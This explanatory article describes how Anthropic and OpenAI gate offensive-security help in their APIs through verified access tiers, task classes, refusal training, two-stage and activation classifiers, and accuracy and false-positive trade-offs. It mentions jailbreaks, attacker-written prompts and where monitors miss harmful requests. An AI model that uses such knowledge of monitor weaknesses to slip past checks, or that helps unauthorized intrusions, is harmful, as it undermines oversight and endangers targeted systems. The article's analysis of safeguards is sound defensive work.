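# Tiered access and usage monitoring for offensive-security capabilities in frontier model APIs

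## What is being gated, and why are general terms of service not enough?

Frontier AI models, the most capable available, are now good enough at computer security to help people break into systems as well as protect them. Developers sell access to these models over the internet, and tiered access means giving some customers more security help than others. A developer blocks the riskier tasks by default, unlocks some of them for customers who have shown who they are and what work they do, and monitors how those customers use the extra access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, run the two best-documented programmes of this kind. Both companies also require every customer to accept written rules, which used to be their main safeguard against misuse.

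### The security work in question

A vulnerability is a weakness that opens a system to attack, such as a login page that lets a visitor through without the right password. An exploit is a technique, often a short program, that uses the weakness to get in. Once a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it can publish a fix, or patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker doesn't know about yet, so there is no patch. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software.

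Defenders need exploits too. In a penetration test, an organization asks someone to try to break into its systems and report what worked. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes testers launching real attacks on real systems and data, using the tools and techniques of actual attackers. A red team acts as an adversary to test an organization's defences. Malware analysts take apart malicious software to learn what it does and how to detect it, which can mean understanding it nearly as well as its author does.

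CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines a hacker as an unauthorized user who gets into an information system or tries to, and a red team as a group authorized to emulate an adversary's attack. Both may type the same commands, and the code alone doesn't show who has permission. Such tasks are dual-use, meaning they serve both authorized security work and attacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page puts penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence in this group. These tasks make up much of security professionals' daily work.

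### Why it matters that the model sits behind an API

Customers reach these models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to a server, which runs the model and returns the answer. Coding tools and chat apps do the same in the background. The customer never holds a copy of the model, so every request passes through systems run by the developer, or by a cloud company under an arrangement with the developer. At that point the developer can inspect the request, refuse it, send it to a weaker model or close the account. But OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when the customer comes through a third-party platform.

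The idea is older than the current programmes. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers should focus less on which parts of an AI system to publish and more on how to structure people's access to it, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. It argues that no amount of published "how to" information enables only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, in which case they could do everything. A developer also can't take back what it has published, but if it hosts the model instead, it can withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

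Shevlane distinguished between use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop the user from removing the use controls. Hosting matters so much because anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can retrain the model to drop its restrictions. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI approved its users, sorted uses into generally safe, disallowed and case-by-case, and could monitor for violations. The 2026 scheme is recognizably the same, applied to security tasks. Shevlane had already listed different access for different types of customer as an option.

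Tiered API access and usage monitoring don't cover models whose weights are free to download. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as its reason for getting strong tools to defenders first. On that view, restricting access gives defenders time more than it provides lasting safety.

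Shevlane also addressed the complaint that structured access concentrates power in the companies, replying that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that open release lets each user use a technology freely but gives no one a say in how others use it. The complaint still has some force. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page describes a trusted-access programme in which customers prove who they are and what they do in return for fewer blocks on security work. Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest tier together with the US government. For everyone else the company decides, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

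### Terms, usage policies and gates

It is easy to run together three instruments that work quite differently.

General terms of service, the contract that comes with an account, cover matters such as payment and liability and typically require the customer to obey the law. A security researcher therefore has to guess how the model's developer views, for example, a scanner that probes thousands of machines.

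Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, building tools to compromise many systems at scale without authorization, creating malware, and developing tools for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline. It permits security research on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, and within the scope of an authorized bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*. Because a usage policy names particular activities, it is far more useful to an honest customer than a general duty to obey the law, but a criminal can still accept it and ignore it.

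A technical gate is software that acts on the request itself. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they run safety classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Unlike a contract, these gates also restrain people who don't care about keeping the terms, such as someone who signed up under a false name and never read them.

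The other big difference is timing. In an August 2025 report on misuse of Claude, Anthropic (2025) described a case in which it banned the account, alerted its partners and introduced new ways to detect the upload, modification and generation of malware. The ban was sensible, but a ban comes after the model has helped, and the person behind the account can open a new one. Anthropic's policy forbids that too, but this rule has the same weakness as the rest of the policy.

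The gate can block work that the policy allows and let through work that it forbids. Anthropic states in its Usage Policy that hitting a real-time block does not by itself mean a customer has broken a rule, and it directs people with legitimate work to the Cyber Verification Program. Approval there loosens the blocks, but the Usage Policy still applies in full. OpenAI's rules also still apply to customers with trusted access. An approved tester who uses the model to attack a company that never agreed to a test would therefore break the policy, even if the gate let the work through.

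### One exploit, two customers

Suppose a hospital runs a file-transfer server with a known vulnerability. A patch exists, but the hospital's IT staff keep putting it off because they doubt that anyone could get in. A penetration tester hired by the hospital asks a model for a working exploit to settle the question. A criminal who found the same server by scanning the internet could send the same prompt, word for word, in order to steal patient records and demand a ransom.

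A rule that looks only at content has to treat the tester and the criminal alike. If the model refuses, the tester writes the exploit by hand or gives up, and the vulnerability may go unfixed. If it answers, the criminal has the exploit. Asking for a reason doesn't help much, since the criminal can claim to be an authorized tester as easily as the tester can. OpenAI made the same point with a milder request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might precede a patch or an attack. It acknowledged that because of this ambiguity, restrictions had long got in the way of good-faith work.

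The differences between a tester and an attacker lie outside the prompt. The tester has a name, an employer and an agreement with the server's owner. A developer can check identity fairly well, using government documents and business registrations. Authorization is harder to check because it applies to a particular test of a particular system, and a tester whose identity has been verified can still go beyond the contract. OpenAI's help page for its programme defines cyber abuse as including any dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization or beyond the authorization granted. A classifier can't determine intent or authorization from the exploit alone. An identity check ties a real person or company to the account, which gives them something to lose, but the developer still has to monitor what they do afterwards.

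The content of a request still matters. Nearly anyone can ask for a review of their own code, and Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, whatever the customer's credentials. The customer's identity matters for the tasks in between, and where a developer draws those boundaries makes a large practical difference.

### What a model can do and what it will do

A model's capability is what it could do without restrictions. Access tiers mostly change its willingness, used loosely here to mean what it will do for a given customer after refusal training and classifiers take effect.

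Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multistage cyber operations. With the safeguards that apply to unapproved customers, all 50 attempts were blocked at the first prompt. With the safeguards for Red Team Access, the programme's tier for authorized offensive testing, no attempt was blocked and the model completed 34. The 16 failures under Red Team Access partly reflect the model's skill, but treating the 50 blocked attempts as a measure of skill would badly underrate the model, because the safeguards alone caused them to fail.

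The capability remains in the model even when the developer restricts access to it, so an attacker who fools the classifiers or takes over an approved customer's account can still use it.

A higher access tier can also change both how often a model refuses and what it is able to do. In April 2026, OpenAI began offering customers in its highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and has been trained for additional security work, including analyzing compiled programs without their source code. For its general-purpose models, OpenAI usually changes only the safeguards, so the same model refuses less for some customers than for others. After OpenAI approves a customer, someone still has to enable the reduced refusals for the workspace, project or request.

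### From a stricter policy to tiers

Anthropic began by making its written rules more specific. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August 2025 and effective a month later, added a section on the compromise of computers, networks and infrastructure. The company cited the rapid progress of agentic tools, which let a model carry out many steps of a task on its own, and the opportunities they created for malware creation, cyberattacks and abuse at scale. It continued to support vulnerability discovery with the system owner's consent. The 2025 policy therefore already used consent to separate permitted from prohibited work, but customers didn't have to prove they had it.

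OpenAI started attaching cyber-specific safeguards to its models the same year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported OpenAI's own figures on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden token to find. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Puzzles are tidier than real networks, so the scores don't translate directly into break-ins, but a jump of that size in three months is hard to dismiss. OpenAI said it would plan for each new model as though it might reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities and matches safeguards to them.

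Trusted Access for Cyber followed on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model's launch as the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman calling it the first model that "hits" High, a stronger claim than the system card supports.

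In the first version, OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and used classifiers to send other high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Individuals could regain access to the full model by verifying their identity online, and businesses could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could apply to an invite-only group. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a few suspicious requests could affect a developer's other work. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

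Customers without approval still face blanket restrictions on capability, as Anthropic's 50 blocked attempts show, and identity determines who is exempt. SiliconANGLE's description of the wider change as a move from blanket restrictions to identity-based controls is therefore about half right. The companies then divided the approved customers. OpenAI added tiers in April, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red arrived in August, broadly for defensive work and authorized offensive work respectively. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. It also merged Project Glasswing into the program. Glasswing had given selected organizations early access to Anthropic's Mythos models to find flaws in their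 own systems.

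## Which security tasks are restricted?

In July 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back on sale after a suspension of nearly three weeks, and explained what the model's safety classifiers were meant to block. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, so the two products differed mostly in their safeguards. Anthropic sorted security work into four capability classes (groups of tasks that a developer allows, restricts or prohibits together): prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. OpenAI's written policy defines abuse mainly by the user's intent and authorization, and hardly mentions tasks.

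### Anthropic's four classes

The prohibited class includes ransomware (which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays), wipers (which erase data), denial-of-service attacks, and sabotage of physical systems such as power, water supply or medical devices. It also includes writing, improving or debugging malware, spreading it through phishing, and running the servers behind it. Prohibited actions inside a compromised network include hiding from security software (defense evasion), directing captured machines from outside (command and control) and copying stolen data out (exfiltration). Attacks on the internet's backbone, such as hijacking the routes that traffic takes between networks, are also prohibited.

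Anthropic calls all security capabilities dual-use, including those it doesn't allow. It prohibits tasks that do little to help defenders directly, are openly criminal or could lead to especially serious harm. According to Anthropic, attackers gain far more from all of these tasks than defenders do. But a task only has to meet one of the three criteria, so Anthropic can prohibit it for its potential harm alone, even if defenders do it regularly.

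The high-risk class includes much of a penetration tester's work: developing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords, turning an ordinary account into an administrator's (privilege escalation), moving from one machine to the next (lateral movement) and breaking out of a virtual machine. It also includes security assessments of industrial control systems, core telephone networks and interbank payment systems. These tasks are risky because they deliberately imitate an attack. According to Anthropic, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who does the work and under what authorization. The company didn't yet have good enough controls to limit such work to people it trusted, so it blocked the whole class for Fable 5 and presented the block as temporary.

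The boundary between the high-risk and prohibited classes depends largely on whether context could make the task acceptable. A power company has good reasons to probe the controls of its own plant, and Anthropic classes that assessment as high-risk, but it classes manipulating the power supply as prohibited, whoever asks. An assessor who wants to prove that an intruder could trip a breaker will come close to that boundary.

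Low-risk tasks are used more often for defence than for attack. They include gathering information from public sources, scanning systems exposed to the internet, researching the dark web, and testing TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests, but it blocked a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

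The benign class covers ordinary IT and defensive work with little or no chance of abuse, such as secure coding, debugging, installing patches, configuring firewalls, reading logs, responding to incidents, studying for a certificate, and asking about historical vulnerabilities. In July it also included malware reverse engineering, a core part of malware analysis. Anthropic regards any block on a benign task as a likely false positive.

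The scheme doesn't cover some related activities, such as fraud, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, game cheating and captcha solving. Anthropic uses other classifiers for some of these and doesn't screen for others, because it doesn't consider all of them harmful. For example, a phishing email that carries malware is a prohibited cyber use, but an email that only persuades someone to make a bank transfer falls under the fraud rules.

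### Vulnerabilities that other models can't find

A request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code can be classed as either high-risk or low-risk dual use, depending on how hard the vulnerabilities are to find. Anthropic's criterion is uplift, meaning what a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. Finding a flaw is high-uplift, and therefore high-risk, if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if other models or tools can.

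Anthropic shares the long-held view of the security community and the US government that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, so a general block on vulnerability finding would do harm. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or from the changes in a patch, so Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. As a precaution, it also tries to block the discovery of very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can identify. Stopping Fable 5 from finding flaws that many other models can find wouldn't hinder attackers much, and it would slow down people who want to fix them.

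However, defenders would most want a frontier model for finding the flaws that nobody else can find. If no widely available tool can find a flaw, ordinary criminals are less likely to find it soon, so the defender loses less by waiting. This is less reassuring for an organization worried about a foreign intelligence service with its own experts.

Anthropic later eased the problem by restricting the model's output. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it. From 21 August, companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through the Claude Security product. They receive a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they can't tell Mythos to turn a finding into an exploit.

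The uplift rule is also hard to apply to a single request. "Check this file for security bugs" is worded the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have overlooked for a decade. A classifier has to evaluate the model's answer as well as the request, or rely on a rougher sign of difficulty.

#### A moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how time affects a jailbreak's grade. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model, meaning tricked it into bypassing its safeguards, and got it to find Log4Shell that month, when by assumption no other tool could. That jailbreak would have been serious on Anthropic's draft grading scale. Today the same jailbreak, with the model doing the same thing, would score zero for capability gain because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects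 it.

In a June 2026 case, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The report names eight models tested on the exploit demonstration, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Fable 5 therefore provided very little uplift.

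Anthropic had the most to gain from that comparison, and it didn't report how many attempts or how much guidance the weaker models needed. A model that finds a flaw once in a thousand tries, or only when someone points it to the right file, is a poor substitute for one that finds it unprompted. Anthropic's draft scale partly accounts for this by lowering the score if an expert has to pick the working outputs from many bad ones.

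A task can be blocked even if it provides little uplift, because Anthropic didn't rely on the uplift test alone. With the US government closely involved, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

If a developer applies the rule consistently, its restrictions should loosen whenever competitors catch up. A vulnerability search that is high-risk in July may be low-risk by December, even if the model, the request and the evidence that customers are trustworthy haven't changed. The least restrictive widely available model then strongly influences what every other developer allows. This makes sense for any one company, which achieves little by restricting a capability that a competitor offers. But each company can point to the others to justify its own policy, and a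 rule that measures only the difference between models doesn't measure how dangerous the capabilities they share have become.

### Intent and authorization at OpenAI

Customers approved for Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme, must agree to its Cyber Abuse Policy. OpenAI defines cyber abuse as the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This includes tampering with data, reading confidential information or knocking a service offline. Dual-use work counts as cyber abuse if it is done with malicious intent, without authorization or beyond what was authorized. The definition doesn't name specific techniques. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply to all customers and have been in force since 20 November, ban the destruction, compromise or breach of "another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity.

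Read literally, the definition also covers successful penetration tests, since they compromise a system's confidentiality. OpenAI clearly doesn't mean to forbid these when they are authorized, because it offers Daybreak Red for authorized security assessments, so the condition about authorization has to apply to the whole definition.

A policy like this distinguishes hired testers from attackers and doesn't need rewriting each time attackers invent a technique. It also covers abuse that any list of dangerous tasks would miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a meaningful share of the threat activity OpenAI saw fell into a "gray zone" of ordinary requests, such as translating text, modifying code or creating a website. A criminal's translation request doesn't fall into any of Anthropic's four classes of cyber task, but it is abuse under OpenAI's policy if it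 helps someone break into a system.

Because a classifier can't determine authorization from a prompt, OpenAI also restricts tasks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the broadly released version of GPT-6 Astra would review code and write patches but refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate that a vulnerability is real. OpenAI's additional terms for government customers forbid activities including deploying or improving malware, credential theft, phishing, data exfiltration and sabotage. Read literally, the terms would prevent a government security team from using this access to send its own staff a test phishing email, even with its director's permission.

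Anthropic's Usage Policy, like OpenAI's, depends heavily on authorization, and the four classes describe what Anthropic's classifiers do. Both companies therefore have contract terms based on permission and technical controls based on the task, and they differ less than their best-known documents suggest.

They still disagree about particular tasks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* treats stealing credentials as clearly malicious, but Anthropic listed it as high-risk dual use, along with other methods testers use to get into a system. Anthropic's classification makes more sense for tests where stolen passwords are the most likely way in.

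### Four requests compared

The table compares how the July classes, the current Claude rules for customers without approval, OpenAI's policy and OpenAI's access levels treat the same four requests.

| Request | Fable 5 class, July 2026 | Claude without approval, since October 2026 | Cyber Abuse Policy | Access level listed for GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review my own code | Benign to high-risk, depending on the flaws | Allowed | Allowed | Standard |
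| Analyse this malware sample | Benign | May be blocked | Allowed, unless meant to help an attack | Daybreak Blue |
| Build an exploit for a system I am hired to test | High-risk dual use | Needs approval | Allowed within the agreed scope | Daybreak Red |
| Write ransomware | Prohibited | Prohibited for extortion, even with approval | Abuse if meant for an attack or unauthorized | None |

Code review is the easy case, although the only evidence that the code is "my own" is the customer's word. The hired tester breaks neither company's policy by asking for an exploit, but without approval will probably not get one from either. The difference between the two approaches matters more after approval, because the agreement with the system's owner then sets the limit.

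A request about malware can change partway through. An analyst may ask what a sample does and then, when it crashes in the isolated test machine, ask for help getting it to run. In July, the first request was treated as benign, but the second looks like debugging malware, which was prohibited.

The approaches differ most on ransomware. A hospital might want imitation ransomware that encrypts dummy files, to test its alarms and backups. Under Anthropic's July classes, the hospital's reasons made no difference. Under a definition based on intent and authorization, an exercise the hospital has approved isn't abuse, though OpenAI's models may still refuse to write the code.

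### Where the lines have moved

Anthropic relaxed the rule on source code within weeks. With Claude Opus 5, also released in July, it kept Fable 5's safeguards but allowed vulnerability discovery in source code at every access level. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship commercial software. Whether a request involves source code or a binary is much easier to check than uplift. The distinction also fits the typical case, since a company has the source code of its own product and an outsider often has only the binary. Open-source software is the exception, because anyone, including attackers, can download the source.

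SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, while still blocking penetration testing and exploit generation. If the change in source-code restrictions accounts for most of that drop, a large majority of Fable 5's blocks had affected people looking for bugs in code they could read. By October, Anthropic said that anyone could use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code.

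Malware analysis moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic classed malware reverse engineering as benign in July, but the same October page listed malware analysis among the work that its classifiers might interrupt. The company now lists it as a use of Defense Access, the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). The July and October statements aren't directly comparable, because the first was for Fable 5 and the second covered Anthropic's public models in general. "May be interrupted" could also equally describe false positives or a deliberate new restriction. Either way, the classifiers may interrupt an analyst who doesn't have approval, which is odd for a task that mainly helps defenders.

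The July prohibited list included defense evasion, which covers getting past antivirus software, disguising code, tampering with logs and "living off the land" (attacking with legitimate tools already installed on the machine). Red teams routinely use these techniques because a client learns little about its ability to detect a careful intruder from an exercise that sets off every alarm. Anthropic acknowledged that defenders regularly use evasion and exfiltration, but said it prohibited both because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

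That reason is defensible, but it fits badly with the company's other documents. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described prohibited activities as almost always malicious, with little or no legitimate defensive application, which is untrue of evasion. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids bypassing endpoint protection and monitoring tools only without authorization. A red team with a signed contract could therefore comply with the policy and still be blocked, and under the rules for Opus and Sonnet at the time, approval didn't lift blocks on prohibited uses. If those models followed the Fable 5 list, an approved team could get help with breaking in but not with staying hidden.

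### What Anthropic prohibits in every tier

The list that now applies to all approved customers is much shorter. Among the things that Anthropic prohibits in every CVP tier are:

- destroying data or devices on a large scale
- denial of service
- causing damage in the physical world
- extortion
- interfering in elections
- any request whose malicious purpose the user has stated

The first four correspond to the destructive attacks and physical sabotage on the July list, with extortion now covering ransomware. Defense evasion, command and control, exfiltration, malware development and backbone attacks have no entry of their own, but Anthropic may still prohibit some of them because the six entries are only examples. The six also apply to vetted customers, whereas the July list described what Fable 5 should block for the general public.

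It is fairer to compare the current list with the July rule for approved users of Opus and Sonnet, which kept mass data exfiltration and ransomware development blocked whatever the customer's status. Neither appears on the current list. Red Team Access also expressly covers adversary emulation and offensive tool development, which are hard to do realistically without some evasion and some remote control of compromised machines. Anthropic has therefore probably opened part of the old prohibited class to approved red teams, although its programme page doesn't specify which part.

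Since July, the list of restricted tasks has changed from mostly techniques to mostly outcomes. This is better for vetted customers, because a red team can rehearse a technique on a willing client without causing the outcome. It also makes classification harder. Before any ransom demand, code that encrypts a folder looks much the same in a backup exercise as in a real attack.

The entry on stated malicious intent brings Anthropic closer to OpenAI's definition of abuse. It applies to any task, even a harmless one, but only if the user reveals the purpose. It will therefore catch careless criminals more often than competent ones.

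## How does the API decide whether to answer a request?

Suppose the penetration tester from the hospital example, whose employer already has approval for Daybreak Red, asks GPT-6 Astra for the exploit through OpenAI's API. The server first checks the settings on the account, the project and the request, and a wrong setting can block the request as easily as suspicious wording can. Classifiers then check the text, and the model itself may decline.

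### Account, project and request settings

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off for a newly approved organization until an administrator turns it on for particular users or API projects. A project is a division of an organization's account with its own keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the server. The tester's software has to use a key from the enabled project. Only an owner of the organization can change a project's Daybreak setting, and OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in the default project. OpenAI warns that a change can take about 15 minutes to take effect.

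The software selects the access program for each request by setting the `access_programs.cyber` field to `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. The value must fit the model. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a request to GPT-6 Sol needs `daybreak_blue` even if the organization is approved for Red. If the software omits the field, GPT-6.1 Terra runs with standard safeguards; other models have their own request settings. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users instead use a toggle that is off by default.

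Even with everything switched on, the choice of model determines whether the customer gets fewer refusals.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organization has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
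| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for the model |

These switches limit the looser checks to traffic that needs them. A company may use one OpenAI account for both its security team and a customer-service chatbot, and OpenAI forbids Daybreak for anything that serves outside customers. But if a colleague forgets to enable a project, a tester whose request is refused may conclude that OpenAI objects to the work. Testing with a harmless question doesn't reveal whether Daybreak is on, because the model answers those either way.

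### Checking the text in two stages

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check on every conversation. First, a fast classifier determines only whether the content is about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry, the other area where OpenAI applies these safeguards. Content on either topic, including any request for a working exploit, goes to a "safety reasoner", a slower model that OpenAI trained to work out where an answer falls in its list of threats. The system blocks answers that fall in a high-risk category. Most traffic never reaches the second stage.

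For customers without trusted access, the second stage blocks the development of exploit chains, which combine several weaknesses into one attack, and large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents. OpenAI still lets these customers look for vulnerabilities in code when a person leads the work. It is therefore concerned partly with scale and autonomy, which a single prompt may not reveal.

Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results, connected services and its memory of earlier conversations, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. An office worker who asks Claude to summarize a shared folder could therefore trigger a cyber block if a colleague on the security team had left exploit code in it.

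### How classifiers differ from trained refusals

The developer trains the main model on examples of requests it should decline, and the model then writes these trained refusals as it would any other answer. A classifier is separate from the main model, so it can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

The separation makes classifiers easier to change. A developer can retrain one without touching the main model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in June, or apply one only to some customers. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes OpenAI's Daybreak Blue as removing the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to refuse less. "Removing" is an overstatement, because OpenAI's troubleshooting page warns approved customers that they may still encounter system-level blocks and refusals by the model even after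 setting everything up correctly.

Trained refusals can also vary between customers, without any change to the classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI trained into the model and can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. With the stricter boundary on, Astra declines most of the dual-use work it would normally do.

Having both layers helps only if they fail on different requests. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful requests. Only 1% get past both if their failures are independent, but the full 10% do if both miss the same requests. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

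OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) measures the trained layer alone. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would get past its earlier models, so Sol's score is low by design and doesn't describe ordinary traffic. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognize one attacker's style.

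A model can also get a high refusal score by refusing too much. The small GPT-6 Luna scored 87.5% on the same tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol scored 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### What activation classifiers add

With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each piece of an answer. When a classifier detects a pattern that suggests the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check on the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the answer resumes.

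An activation classifier can catch a problem before the harmful text reaches the customer. It probably adds little computation, because the model has to produce its activations anyway. A false alarm usually means only a short wait for the customer, so OpenAI can make the first alarm quite sensitive. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells customers that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that they have broken a rule.

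OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It uses them only for higher-risk cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't have them. Like other classifiers, they can't detect whether the hospital authorized the tester's exploit.

### How accurate are the checks?

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's two-stage system on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic conversations. The system flagged 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity examples and 94.8% of the harmful biology examples. It could flag a higher share of everyday harmful requests, because many of those are more blatant.

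For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on generated answers. If these figures refer to the same examples as the overall score, checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point. The two checks would then be missing mostly the same conversations, which weakens a layered defence.

OpenAI published no false-positive rate with these recall figures, and recall means little without one, since a system that blocked everything would score 100%. The missing rate also makes it hard to interpret OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. Some of that increase must be harmless work, but the figure doesn't show how much.

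The Astra system card reports the rates of both correct and wrong refusals for biology. SecureBio, an outside organization, tested the model together with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. There is no reason to expect the same numbers for cybersecurity, but a similar trade-off seems likely.

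Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists three kinds of block for which customers pay even if they receive no output: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic charges for these to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and chose these three because it measures few false positives for them. It doesn't charge for cyber blocks, evidently because it isn't confident enough in their accuracy.

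### Why most blocks can be wrong

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests, or 950, and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones, or about 200,000.

The classifier stops 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also wrongly blocks 2% of the 9,999,000 harmless requests, or about 200,000. Fewer than 1 in 200 blocked requests is harmful, so it would be unreasonable to treat a single block as evidence that the customer is a criminal.

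Improving the classifier's recall would barely increase the share of blocks that are correct. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful requests, over 99% of its blocks would be wrong. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.2% would help much more, because false blocks would fall to about 20,000 and 1 block in 22 would be correct.

This is a good argument for a second stage. Suppose the developer sends everything the original classifier flags to a slower check, which clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the true ones. About 10,000 false blocks and 900 correct ones remain, so about 1 block in 12 is correct. But the developer now misses about 100 harmful requests instead of 50.

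The risk of a false block also grows over long tasks. An AI agent working through a large codebase may make hundreds of requests. If each request had an independent 2% chance of being falsely blocked, an agent making 100 requests would have an 87% chance of at least one interruption. Real errors cluster around security-related text rather than occurring independently, so a typical customer will see fewer interruptions than this and a security researcher may see more. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might interrupt long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

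### The safety margin and the decision rule

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier launch, so the API blocked any request that didn't look very clearly safe. A developer might block requests that are probably harmless if it expects answering a harmful request to do much more damage than refusing a harmless one.

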